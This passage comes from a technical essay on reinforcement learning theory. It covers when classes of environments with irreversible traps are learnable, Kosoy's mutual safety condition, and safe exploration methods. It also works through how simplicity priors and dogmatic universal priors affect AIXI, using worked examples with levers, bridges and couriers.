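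The theorem needs this condition, but a particular class may be learnable without it. Ryabko and Hutter note that without environment 0, some policy learns the remaining environments, although none of them is value-stable. They also show that the class must be countable. Predicting an unknown sequence of 0s and 1s is value-stable, since someone who knows the sequence can start predicting correctly at any time. But for every deterministic policy, some sequence makes all its predictions wrong.

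The counterexample also depends on judging a single policy over an endless run. If each discount rate can have its own policy, the whole class is learnable, including environment 0. At γ = 0.999999, the agent can take a 100 times and then b slightly more than 100 times, continuing with b if it gives reward and otherwise returning to a. This test loses at most about 0.0002 of value and detects every environment s up to s = 100. As γ approaches one, the agent can lengthen the test while the value lost still shrinks to zero. A policy designed for one γ can test once at the start, but a single policy for all discount rates has to repeat the test forever, and each repetition loses about as much value as everything before it.

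### Recovery within a hypothesis, safety between hypotheses

Value-stability is a property of a single environment, and it requires that an agent be able to recover from any sequence of actions, including those no sensible agent would try. The lever machine (0.9, 0.5, pit) is not value-stable, because an agent that pulls lever 3 cannot recover. Ryabko and Hutter's theorem therefore does not cover the pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.9, pit), although an agent can easily learn this pair by avoiding lever 3.

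Mutual safety doesn't restrict lever 3 in this case because neither hypothesis's best policy uses it. But mutual safety depends on comparing the hypotheses with each other, so a class can stop being mutually safe when it gains a hypothesis. Adding a value-stable environment to a class of value-stable environments, by contrast, keeps the class value-stable.

For finite processes, mutual safety is a more general condition than value-stability. If a finite process is value-stable, the best attainable average reward is the same after every history, so no reachable action is a trap. Any class of such processes with the same states, actions and rewards is therefore mutually safe once we delete the unreachable states.

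Ryabko and Hutter also extend their theorem to environments with traps, but in those environments the policy guarantees only the average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible history. For any lever machine with a pit, that average is 0.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Kosoy has constructed a pair of history-dependent environments that an agent cannot learn even with the help of a sane advisor. The actions are a, b and c ("commit"). The agent receives no reward until it first takes c. If it does so at step τ, it can receive rewards from then until step 2τ, but never afterwards. In the first environment, each of these steps gives a reward of 1 with probability equal to the share of a among the first τ actions. In the second, the probability is the share of b.

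Under the first hypothesis, the best policy takes a for τ steps and then commits. Its value is about γ^τ − γ^(2τ), which is largest when γ^τ = 1/2. The agent should commit after about 0.69/(1−γ) steps, or 6,900 steps at γ = 0.9999, which gives a value of 1/4. Taking b once by mistake lowers the value by only about 0.36(1−γ).

To cover such environments, Kosoy adapts the definition of a sane advisor. The advisor must still take an optimal action with at least some fixed probability. The probability of any other action must shrink exponentially with the value it loses, at a rate that increases as γ approaches one but more slowly than 1/(1−γ). The probability of an action that loses any fixed amount therefore goes to zero as γ approaches one, but the advisor may still take actions that lose an amount of order 1−γ. This means that an advisor who chooses between a and b by coin toss until the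 best time to commit is sane under either hypothesis.

Without the advisor, the agent has no evidence before it commits, and afterwards its actions make no difference. If the share of a is f when the agent commits, its value is at most f/4 under the first hypothesis and (1−f)/4 under the second. In the limit the two regrets add up to at least 1/4, so one of them is at least 1/8.

The advisor's coin tosses reveal nothing, but the timing of c gives a clue, because an advisor who has seen few useful actions should wait longer. Kosoy ignores this clue and treats the two hypotheses as indistinguishable until someone commits. To use it, the agent can take a for 0.69/(1−γ) steps and then delegate. If the first hypothesis is true, the advisor commits immediately. If the second is true, the advisor waits and the agent learns which hypothesis holds, but by then it can attain only about 0.094 instead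 of 0.25. An agent that chooses at random whether to begin with a or b has a regret of about 0.08 under each hypothesis. No policy does better in the limit, so the class is still unlearnable.

### The step that fails

The proof for finite processes bounds how much each episode of T steps can worsen the agent's position. It uses the facts that value-preserving actions keep the expected V⁰ constant and that V differs from V⁰ by at most tₖ(1−γ) in every state. Kosoy concludes that an episode of any length does at most 2tₖ(1−γ) damage, so making episodes longer, and therefore fewer, makes the total damage as small as desired.

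In the example with c, the first fact still holds. V⁰ is 1/4 after every history without a commitment, and both a and b preserve it. The second fact fails because no single tₖ covers all histories. When n is small compared with the horizon, V after n wrong actions is about 0.11n(1−γ) below its limit, and about 0.36n(1−γ) below what it would be after n right actions. An episode of T wrong actions therefore does damage proportional to T. The number of episodes that matter shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so longer episodes do not reduce the total damage.

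The proof's bound on the reward missed within episodes does not help either. In a finite process, the agent learns something whenever it misses reward by following the wrong policy. Here no policy earns anything before the agent commits, so the agent misses no reward and learns nothing. It gets its first evidence only after a number of steps proportional to the horizon, so a more patient agent waits longer.

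Taking the limit separately for each history also leads to a bad policy. The value of committing after any fixed number of steps tends to zero as γ approaches one, so c counts as a trap in the limit. But an agent that always avoided c would never earn any reward.

### Small losses that add up without an advisor

Kosoy's pair of hypotheses doesn't show whether mutual safety is enough for learning, because the best policy for one hypothesis eventually commits after a long run of the action that is wrong for the other. A variant of the pair, which is not Kosoy's, removes this conflict.

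The agent first waits for N steps, where it chooses N, and then takes N actions that determine its later rewards. On each of the next N steps, it gets reward 1 with a probability equal to the fraction of those actions that were a under one hypothesis, or the fraction that were b under the other. Then the rewards stop. The best value is about γ^(2N) − γ^(3N) under either hypothesis, which is 4/27 when γ^N = 2/3. The two best policies wait equally long and differ only in whether they then take a or b.

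A wrong action in the scoring phase loses 1/N of the reward from N steps, so the loss is at most 1−γ. After any history, however long, each action of one best policy is therefore almost harmless under the other hypothesis. But the scoring phase ends before the agent sees any evidence. The two regrets add up to at least 4/27 in the limit, so one of them is at least 2/27, or about 0.07. With unlimited memory, mutual safety has to limit how these losses accumulate, as well as the loss from each action.

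### Why a limit in time forgives traps

Much of the theory of unrestricted environments uses a weaker criterion instead. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its future value approaches the best attainable from the history it has reached. A weak version requires this only on average over time. They acknowledge that an agent that deliberately enters an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, since no policy can do better from there. In the two-button example, every policy that ever presses a button meets this criterion.

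The criterion is therefore achievable for classes that are unlearnable when regret counts from the first step. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that under posterior sampling the expected gap to the best attainable future value tends to zero for any countable class. To bound the total reward lost since the start, they also need to assume that the loss from acting arbitrarily for t steps and optimally afterwards tends to zero as t grows. They call this assumption recoverability, but it differs from Ryabko and Hutter's condition of the same name.

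With a constant discount rate, this assumption excludes even mild accidents. If the agent can jam a machine for ten steps at any time, then at γ = 0.99 a jam loses about a tenth of the attainable value, whether it happens at step one or step one million. Leike and colleagues therefore also consider discounting with a horizon that grows over time. However, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) suggests that such a horizon may grow faster than the agent can learn about events further ahead.

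Asymptotic optimality can also drive an agent into traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment never lets an agent earn nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. In particular, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation. The agent must keep trying everything because, for anything it stops trying, there is a computable environment in which trying it would lead to much higher reward. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

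The criterion is weak partly because the class of environments is so broad. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only notion of optimality for the general problem that is neither trivial nor subjective. Traps still count against the agent in the limit in γ, because value is always measured from the first step.

### A uniform version of mutual safety

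The following condition is a proposal, not a published theorem. For each hypothesis i and discount rate γ, choose a policy πᵢ that is optimal under i at that rate. Call an action permitted after a given history if at least one of these policies takes it there. The class is uniformly mutually safe if there is a function D, with D(T)/T tending to zero as T grows, such that for every hypothesis j and every γ close enough to one

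E[Vⱼ after T steps of πⱼ] − E[Vⱼ after T steps of σ] ≤ D(T) · (1−γ).

Here σ is any policy that takes only permitted actions, and both expectations are under hypothesis j and start from the same history. The inequality must hold for every starting history that permitted actions can produce, with the same D for all of them. This means that an agent that spends T steps following the best policies of other hypotheses may lose only a small fraction of T steps' reward.

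This condition combines the two earlier ones. Like Ryabko and Hutter's, it compares an agent that has acted optimally with one that has to catch up, but the second agent has taken only actions that are optimal under some hypothesis in the class. A finite, mutually safe class of finite processes satisfies the condition, with D equal to twice the largest slope tₖ. The variant with a scoring phase violates it, because T wrong actions do damage proportional to T.

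For a finite class of N hypotheses, the rest of Kosoy's argument appears to carry over. Her bound on the reward missed within episodes uses what the agent learns from its rewards and does not require finitely many states. The average regret would then be at most a constant times

ηN + D(T)/T + √((1−γ)T ln N / η),

where η is again the probability below which the agent drops a hypothesis. This tends to zero if η shrinks and T grows slowly enough as γ approaches one. For a countable class, it would be enough that every finite subset satisfies the condition with its own D.

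The policies πᵢ may change with γ because one policy may not suit every γ close to one. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2008) gives conditions under which a single policy is nearly optimal for every γ close enough to one. The example with c has no such policy, because the best time to commit keeps getting later as γ approaches one.

The proposed condition is sufficient but not necessary. The class consisting of environment 0 and all the environments s is learnable in the limit of γ, but it violates the condition because every extra a lengthens the run of b that the agent needs. The condition is also harder to check than mutual safety for finite processes. There are infinitely many histories, so linear programs over a list of states no longer suffice, and a proof that a class satisfies the condition has to use the structure of its environments.

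## Which natural classes satisfy the condition?

Mutual safety holds if no hypothesis contains a trap, because every policy is then safe under every hypothesis, however much the hypotheses otherwise disagree. A class with traps can also satisfy the condition, either because all its hypotheses have traps at the same actions or because good policies never need the actions that are traps under only some hypotheses. Each of these three cases requires different knowledge about the environment before the agent starts.

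### Classes without traps

In a bandit, such as any lever machine without a pit, the result of an action depends only on that action. One bad pull loses at most 1−γ of value, so every lever is value-preserving, and Kosoy notes that even pulling levers at random counts as sane. Any collection of bandits is therefore mutually safe. The learnability theorem covers only countable classes, but the single strategy of testing levers for longer as γ approaches one works for all winning probabilities. The agent only has to know beforehand that no pull affects later ones. A machine that jams permanently after a hundred pulls of the same lever would violate that assumption.

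The condition can hold even if the environment gets permanently worse, as long as the agent's actions don't affect the decline, because an unavoidable loss is not a trap. One example is a machine whose levers all win less often as it ages. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy proposes a general model of this kind, the foreground MDP. Its state has two parts, a background that changes regardless of what the agent does and a foreground that the agent can affect. She suggests looking for regret bounds that depend on how quickly the agent can move between foreground states, but not on how long the background takes to recover.

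The second trap-free class consists of communicating processes. *REGAL* (2012) defines a process as communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. In a finite process there is then a number D, the diameter, such that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. An agent in state s can travel to state t and behave optimally from there, and each step of delay costs at most 1−γ. So

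Vₖ(t, γ) − Vₖ(s, γ) ≤ D(1−γ).

The difference in value between the best and worst states vanishes as γ approaches one. With a diameter of 50, for example, it is at most 0.005 at γ = 0.9999. V⁰ is therefore the same in every state, and every action is value-preserving.

The same holds for weakly communicating processes, which may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever its policy. *REGAL* treats this class as the most general one for which a regret guarantee from any starting state is possible, because in other processes the agent might start where it can't reach the best rewards.

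The agent doesn't have to know which states are reachable. In the mountain car problem, a standard test in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley, the usual table of positions and speeds includes combinations that can't physically occur. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, show that existing optimistic algorithms can have linear regret when the table contains such states. Their own algorithm needs no prior knowledge, and its total regret over T steps is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

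D · √(Γ · S · A · T).

Here S is the number of communicating states, D is the diameter of that part of the process, A is the number of actions, and Γ is the largest number of communicating states that can follow a single action. Regret per step therefore roughly halves each time the horizon quadruples.

Learning can be extremely slow even without traps. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal that accepts a password of n binary digits. The agent enters one digit per step, gets a reward of 1 per step once the password is right, and returns to the start after a wrong attempt. With 20 digits, an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in about 40 steps, but an agent that doesn't know it needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or ten million steps, to find it. At γ = 0.9999, the second agent's regret averaged over all possible passwords is above 0.99. The class is mutually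 safe and therefore learnable, but regret becomes small only at horizons far beyond ten million steps.

Few real environments are free of traps. Kosoy's example of a trap is jumping off a cliff. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) similarly notes that most machines would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent.

### Hazards that all hypotheses share

A class of environments with traps satisfies mutual safety if the set of value-preserving actions A⁰ₖ(s) is the same under every hypothesis k. An action that is optimal under one hypothesis is value-preserving under that hypothesis, and therefore under all the others. This satisfies even the strict version of mutual safety, which requires every optimal action to be safe, so the agent can break ties in any way.

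A warehouse robot might be in this position if its designers know exactly where the floor ends at the loading dock, but not which shelves hold the goods that customers will order most. The robot can try any route between the shelves as long as it stays away from the edge.

Engineers often enforce such limits with a safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions during training and use. In a class with shared hazards, a filter that blocks exactly the traps does not reduce performance in the limit, though Oh, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that people often expect filters to do so. A filter that also blocks harmless actions can reduce performance if one of them is the best action under some hypothesis.

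The hypotheses must agree on which actions are traps, not just on which are irreversible. Suppose the agent can either pull a lever that wins with probability 0.6 or go through a door, which locks behind the agent, to reach a second lever. Two hypotheses agree that the door locks, but the second lever wins with probability 0.3 under one and 0.9 under the other. Going through the door is then a trap under the first hypothesis and optimal under the second. The designers therefore also need to know the rewards available after an irreversible action.

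Designers may know only one safe way for an agent to behave. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a conservative policy that may perform poorly, taken for example from a simulator or old data. Their algorithm explores optimistically with a probabilistic model of the environment and falls back on the conservative policy when necessary. They prove that it remains safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy. Besides a safe fallback, the agent needs some way to predict which untried actions are safe. Lever 2 is a safe fallback for the pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9), but no agent can learn that pair.

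### A suspect bridge and a safe road

The hypotheses can also differ about a hazard if the agent can do just as well without going near it. In the following grid, a courier moves one square per step and gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers from the depot to the village.

| | West bank | River | East bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | path | road | path |
| Row 2 | depot | water | village |
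| Row 3 | path | water | path |
| Row 4 | path | old bridge | path |

Entering the river is fatal under both hypotheses. The bridge is sound under the first, but under the second it is rotten and drops the courier into the water.

The road takes four steps each way, so the courier can make a delivery every eight steps and earn 0.125 per step. The route over a sound bridge takes six steps each way, so the courier would earn about 0.083 per step. The best policy from the depot uses the road under both hypotheses, so the courier never has to find out whether the bridge is sound.

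Strictly speaking, this pair still fails the full version of mutual safety. If the courier is in row 4 on the west bank with a parcel, a sound bridge would save it two steps, so crossing is the only optimal action there under the first hypothesis and a trap under the second. But those two steps are worth only about 0.25(1−γ). The relaxed version of the condition, which requires only that each hypothesis have a safe policy with the best long-run average reward, holds in every square on dry land. The courier can earn 0.125 per step from any of them without using the bridge. (In the water, all actions are equally bad.)

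The courier may also be uncertain about other things, such as which of several villages on the east bank pays best. It can try them all by road. This doesn't require anyone to know whether the bridge is sound, as long as someone knows that the bridge can't lead to a higher long-run average reward than the road.

The example no longer satisfies the condition when the bridge is the only fast route. Suppose a landslide has covered the road with mud, adding eight steps to each crossing. A delivery by road now takes 24 steps and earns about 0.042 per step. If the bridge is rotten, the road is the only way across. If the bridge is sound, the courier can earn twice as much by using it, so banning it would halve V⁰ and violate even the relaxed condition.

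The class is also unlearnable, because nothing on the road indicates the state of the bridge. The same calculation as for (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, pit) gives a worst-case regret of 1/48 in the limit, which the courier attains by trying the bridge with probability 1/2. This regret is a quarter of the best attainable value if the bridge is sound, and half of the best attainable value if it is rotten.

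A disputed hazard can also make an apparently harmless square dangerous. Suppose the courier can jump down to a ledge beside the bridge but can leave it only over the bridge. Standing on the ledge does no damage, but if the bridge is rotten, the courier will never make another delivery. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) lets the agent enter a state only if it can both reach that state and return from it through safe states. The set A⁰ already covers this case, because if the bridge is rotten, V⁰ on the ledge is 0, which makes the jump a trap.

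### A machine that marks safe actions

Whether an action is safe often depends on what has happened before. A frozen river, for example, might be safe to cross only after three nights of frost in a row. Kosoy has sketched a class that allows for this. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and a rule for moving between them, reads each event as it happens and marks the actions that are currently safe. The agent has a mixture of hypotheses, each with a prior weight. Under every hypothesis in the mixture, the marked actions are guaranteed to cause no long-term loss.

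For the river, the machine needs four states, representing zero, one, two, and three or more frosty nights in a row. It marks the crossing as safe only in the last state. The hypotheses may differ on everything else, such as where the hunting is best on the far side.

The hypotheses in her sketch are a variant of regular decision processes. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) describes these as environments in which a hidden finite-state automaton captures how future observations and rewards depend on the past. They fall between finite processes whose state the agent sees and environments with unlimited memory.

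Mutual safety requires all hypotheses to have the same states, but each hypothesis may have a different automaton. For a finite class, one can run all the automata side by side on the events that actually occur and treat the combination of their states, together with the latest observation, as a single state. The combined process is finite, so by the learnability theorem any finite class of regular decision processes without traps is learnable. However, the number of combined states grows quickly, and ten automata with ten states each can produce ten billion combinations.

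Kosoy's variant also allows a hypothesis to leave some probabilities open, for example by specifying only that a lever wins with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes decision processes in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Such a model can merge many detailed states into one and still guarantee some level of performance in the detailed environment.

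A guarantee of no long-term loss is not enough for mutual safety, because the marked actions may all be poor. Kosoy therefore requires separately that the mixture be learnable. Mutual safety would instead require the marked actions in every state to include an optimal action for each hypothesis. The relaxed version requires only that an agent confined to marked actions can still reach the best long-run average under each hypothesis. With exact probabilities, the arguments already given show that a finite class meeting either requirement is learnable. There is no such proof yet for open probabilities, because the existing one relies on the expected value of V⁰ staying constant after every safe action.

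The machine is useful because it separates what the designers must know from what the agent can learn. The designers have to specify the marks correctly, but the marks can be much simpler than the hypotheses.

### Is the physical world such a class?

Kosoy has suggested that humanity has avoided traps mainly because it lives in a favourable environment, where it's hard to cause great destruction. She points out that in billions of years of evolution, no gene sequence has destroyed all life on Earth. Evolution tries changes roughly at random, so this is some evidence that random changes rarely do global damage. But it is weak evidence about deliberate plans, and it is subject to a selection effect, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life survived.

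In a discussion with Kosoy, the researcher Jessica Taylor listed features of the universe that make many traps avoidable, although she doubts that the real world as a whole belongs to a class that an agent can safely learn by exploring. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times, and they act locally. The predictable effects of a local action usually stay local, and most eventually dissipate, for example as heat. Some leave only a statistical trace, such as the production lost to an earthquake. Small things also often resemble large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation.

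Her other points concern agents. When small changes to a system have large, predictable effects, as in a computer, an agent has often built and maintained the system, so at least somebody can understand it. Evolution or a designer gives an agent beliefs suited to its surroundings. If an agent has many copies, some can fail and the successful ones can take over their resources. Neighbours with similar interests, such as parents, tend to make an agent's surroundings safer.

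Kosoy sees the points about locality, dissipation and multiple agents as special cases of a single assumption, that the environment is effectively reversible for the human species as a whole as long as nobody applies too much optimization power. She suggests measuring this power by how far a policy departs from a baseline policy, and perhaps also by how much computation it requires. The second law of thermodynamics rules out literal reversibility, but people can repair most damage because the sun provides a steady supply of usable energy.

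Dissipation is the easiest of these ideas to make exact. Suppose that whatever the agent does now, it can afterwards bring its expected reward n steps later to within c·λⁿ of what it would have been after the best action, for some constant c and some λ below one. The total loss from a single action is then at most

c(1−γ)/(1−λ).

For c = 1 and λ = 0.999, this is 0.1 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999999. If the assumption holds under every hypothesis, no hypothesis has a trap and the class is mutually safe. But the assumption is far too strong for the world as a whole, because fires and epidemics start small and act locally, and then grow. A fall from a cliff stays local, but its effect on the person who falls is permanent. Kosoy's restriction to the species as a whole is therefore essential, since humanity can recover from one person's accident even if that person does not.

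Locality can help an agent establish that particular actions are safe. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), an agent that doesn't know where an action leads treats it as safe if every outcome it considers possible is in a set of states already known to be safe. A robot that knows a move takes it at most one square can therefore try any move in the middle of a safe area, even if it doesn't know which direction it will go. The method needs an initial safe set, which locality doesn't provide.

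Similarity between situations can also help if a mentor provides the first examples. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes local generalization, which means that the agent can transfer what a mentor shows it to similar situations. The paper left open whether this assumption is enough for decision processes with irreversible actions and only one attempt. Plaut and colleagues have since given an algorithm for this case. Its regret and the number of times it asks for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

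Small-scale experiments work differently, because they help the agent discover which hypothesis is true. The courier could roll a heavy stone onto the bridge. If a sound bridge would hold the stone and a rotten one would not, the class becomes learnable even with mud on the road. It still isn't mutually safe, because until the courier has done the test, crossing is optimal under one hypothesis and a trap under the other. The test also can't rule out a third hypothesis, under which the bridge holds stones but breaks under couriers. Kosoy notes that analytic functions, the smooth functions given by power series, would rule out such exceptions, because knowing one exactly on a small interval determines it everywhere. A computer program, however, can contain an "if" clause that changes its behaviour outside the range anyone has tested.

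Reversibility under limited optimization requires more work, because one would first have to choose a baseline policy and show that it rarely falls into traps under any hypothesis. One way to limit optimization is then to require that no course of events be more than C times as likely under the agent's policy as under the baseline. If the baseline falls into a trap with probability δ over some period, the agent does so with probability at most Cδ.

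However, mutual safety concerns the best policies, which can differ greatly from any baseline. Suppose the baseline picks one of four directions at random at each step. It then follows any particular ten-move path with a probability of about one in a million, so a policy that always follows that path has a C of about a million. To keep that policy's risk below 1 percent, the baseline's own risk over those ten steps would have to be below one in 100 million. Effective reversibility would therefore imply mutual safety only if we also assume that the best policy for each hypothesis, or one with the same long-run average, stays within the limit on optimization.

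Even a small risk per step adds up as γ approaches one. If the baseline has a one in a million chance of an avoidable permanent disaster at each step, its value falls by about 1 percent at γ = 0.9999 but by about 91 percent at γ = 0.9999999. The exact condition allows no such risk. For a finite class, it holds if and only if some baseline that acts only on the current state is sane under every hypothesis.

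The requirement that the baseline act only on the current state matters. Kosoy observes that assuming some baseline avoids traps adds little, because for any learnable class the baseline can be the learning algorithm itself. She suggests restricting the computation a baseline may use.

Kosoy also considers allowing irreversible damage that stays local, provided there is enough space. A colony with 10,000 equal fields might ruin ten of them while it learns to farm. It permanently loses 0.1 percent of its harvest, so its regret doesn't tend to zero and each ruinous experiment counts as a trap. Most people would still say the colony had learned to farm. A tolerance for small losses with a limit on their total, like the one suggested for fixed discount rates, would cover this case.

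Together, Taylor's observations make it plausible that many everyday settings are close to mutually safe for a cautious agent on a limited horizon. They don't yet define a class of hypotheses, and the physical arguments give the least support to the step from cautious behaviour to optimal policies.

### Two safe classes can make an unsafe one

Merging several narrow classes that satisfy the condition can produce a broad class that does not. Suppose that cars drive on the left under every hypothesis in one class and on the right under every hypothesis in another. Within each class, the hypotheses differ only in which streets are fastest. Each class is mutually safe because the hazards are the same under all its hypotheses. In the merged class, a policy that is optimal under a hypothesis from one of the original classes leads to a head-on collision under the hypotheses from the other.

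A driver who can watch the traffic before setting off can still learn the merged class. If there is nothing to watch, the driver is in the same position as the agent at the two buttons. The lever machine gives an exact example. All hypotheses of the form (p, q, pit), with p and q positive, form a mutually safe class, as do all those of the form (pit, q, r), with q and r positive. But the union of these classes contains (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9), which no agent can learn together.

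Whether the union of two classes is mutually safe can be checked from a summary of each class. For each state, the summary lists the actions that are value-preserving under every hypothesis in the class. The union is mutually safe if and only if, in every state, each hypothesis from either class has an optimal action that appears on both lists.

If every class in a sequence is mutually safe and contains the one before it, their union is also mutually safe. As shown earlier, any failure would involve at most |A| + 1 hypotheses, and these would all be in a single class in the sequence. By Zorn's lemma, every mutually safe class therefore lies within a maximal one, which can't be extended without breaking the condition. But there are many maximal classes and no largest one. No mutually safe class contains both (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9), so a designer has to exclude at least one of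 them, and mutual safety gives no reason to prefer either.

Merging trap-free classes always preserves mutual safety, but adding a trap-free hypothesis to a class with traps can break it. For example, adding (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) to a class that contains (0.9, 0.5, pit) breaks mutual safety.

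## Why do broad priors violate the condition?

A designer who can't decide between narrow classes may prefer to include everything and use a prior to express what is likely. This is usually a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Such a prior covers nearly every hypothesis, including pairs that violate mutual safety. For almost any environment, a slightly longer description can specify a second environment that punishes the best policy for the first.

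Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known simplicity prior in 1964. It gives an environment k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, but every computable environment gets a positive weight. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent with a universal prior of this kind. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner.

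### A punishing copy of each environment

If a program can compute an environment's best policy, the program for the punishing copy can run the environment and that policy side by side. The copy behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent's actions differ from the policy's. The first time they match, the reward drops to 0 for ever.

For the lever machine (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), the best policy always pulls lever 1, so the copy is (pit, 0.5, 0.3). Lever 1 is the only optimal lever under the original and a trap under the copy, so the pair is not mutually safe. It is not learnable either, because levers 2 and 3 win equally often under both hypotheses and reveal nothing. If the best lever wins with probability v and the second-best with probability w, the same calculation as for (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, pit) gives a worst-case regret that tends to

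w(v − w)/v.

This is 2/9 for v = 0.9 and w = 0.5.

Some environments need a slightly different copy. Under (0.9, pit, pit), only lever 1 has any lasting value, so a copy that only moved the pit behind lever 1 would contain no trap, because the agent would have no lasting value to lose. The copy (pit, 1, pit) avoids this problem by also rewarding lever 2. Under (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), all levers are equally good, so the agent can avoid the pit in a single copy by choosing a lever that is safe there. Three copies, each with the pit behind a different lever, together violate the condition.

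For a finite process, describing the copy takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing the original, because a program can calculate the best policy from the original's description. If that number is 20, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight. This ratio does not depend on γ, so it doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more patient. Restricting the prior to programs that run quickly doesn't remove the copies, because once a program has the policy in a table, checking the agent's action against it takes one comparison per step.

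Experience never rules out every copy, because a copy can imitate the original until step n and only then start to punish lever 1. Writing down n takes little more than log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a million. An agent that has safely pulled lever 1 a million times has refuted only the copies with a smaller n. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a related result for Solomonoff's prior. An agent's confidence that rewards will never be negative in the future can grow more slowly than any computable function, although its confidence about the near future typically rises much sooner.

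### What remains of AIXI's optimality

In the class of all computable environments, after any history, every action is ruinous in some environment where another action would have been safe, so no action is value-preserving under all hypotheses. An agent that banned every suspect action would have no actions left, and Kosoy's expanding safety envelope would fail at the first step.

Because the class is unlearnable, Kosoy concludes that AIXI satisfies no interesting regret bound. Still, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. The pair (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and (pit, 0.5, 0.3) is a small example. A Bayes-optimal agent that considers only these two hypotheses pulls lever 1 whenever the copy's probability is below 4/9, so it does so at once if the copy has a millionth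 of the weight. Its regret is then 0 under the original and 0.5 under the copy.

Deleting all hypotheses with traps would make the prior unrealistic, because it would leave out the possibility of the agent's own destruction. Kosoy points out that one can model any event that destroys the agent, or rewrites its program, as a move to a state with no way out. The agent can't learn to anticipate such a state by visiting it, because after the first visit it can no longer use what it has learned.

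### Priors that hold an agent to an arbitrary policy

Punishing copies would hardly affect what AIXI does if they always had a millionth of the weight, but simplicity alone does not determine their weight. The length of a program also depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program.

This choice matters little for pure prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, it makes a number of errors that is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the machine changes that complexity by at most a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For any computable policy π, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected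 future reward stays above a small threshold ε.

Their construction starts from an ordinary universal prior. Averaging all environments with its weights gives a single mixed environment ξ. They then define an environment ν that has the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent acts as π would, and gives reward 0 for ever after the first departure. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every computable environment still has positive weight in ξ′, because it has positive weight in ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1+ε), or about 99 percent when ε = 0.01. A departure from π is worth at most ε/(1+ε), because the agent can earn reward afterwards only if ν is false. Following π is worth more than that as long as its expected value under ξ exceeds ε. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

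The policy π can be poor. If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per step. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also earns 1/3, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2. In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI pulling any lever that sometimes wins.

Leike and Hutter's theorem concerns a given discount function, but the failure persists as γ approaches one. Suppose (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) is true and π always pulls lever 2. The value of π under ξ is at least about half the probability that ξ currently assigns to the true hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, a standard bound for martingales, this probability has at least a 99 percent chance of never falling below a hundredth of its initial value. If ε is small enough, the agent therefore pulls lever 2 forever in at least 99 percent of runs. Its regret tends to at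 least 0.396, and the same prior has this effect at every γ close to one.

A machine can produce a dogmatic prior without being strange or complicated. On such a machine, programs written for the original machine need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits for ε = 0.001. A translator in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the original machine, π and ε. Accepting only machines that have short translators to and from a reference machine would still require someone to choose the reference. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

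*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has a variant closer to the punishing copies above. The variant pairs each environment with a copy that behaves the same while the agent follows π but punishes every departure from it, and gives the copy much more weight than the original. If π is "always pull lever 2", the copy of (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) is (pit, 0.5, pit). As with the pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, pit), the agent stays with lever 2 and never learns which hypothesis is true.

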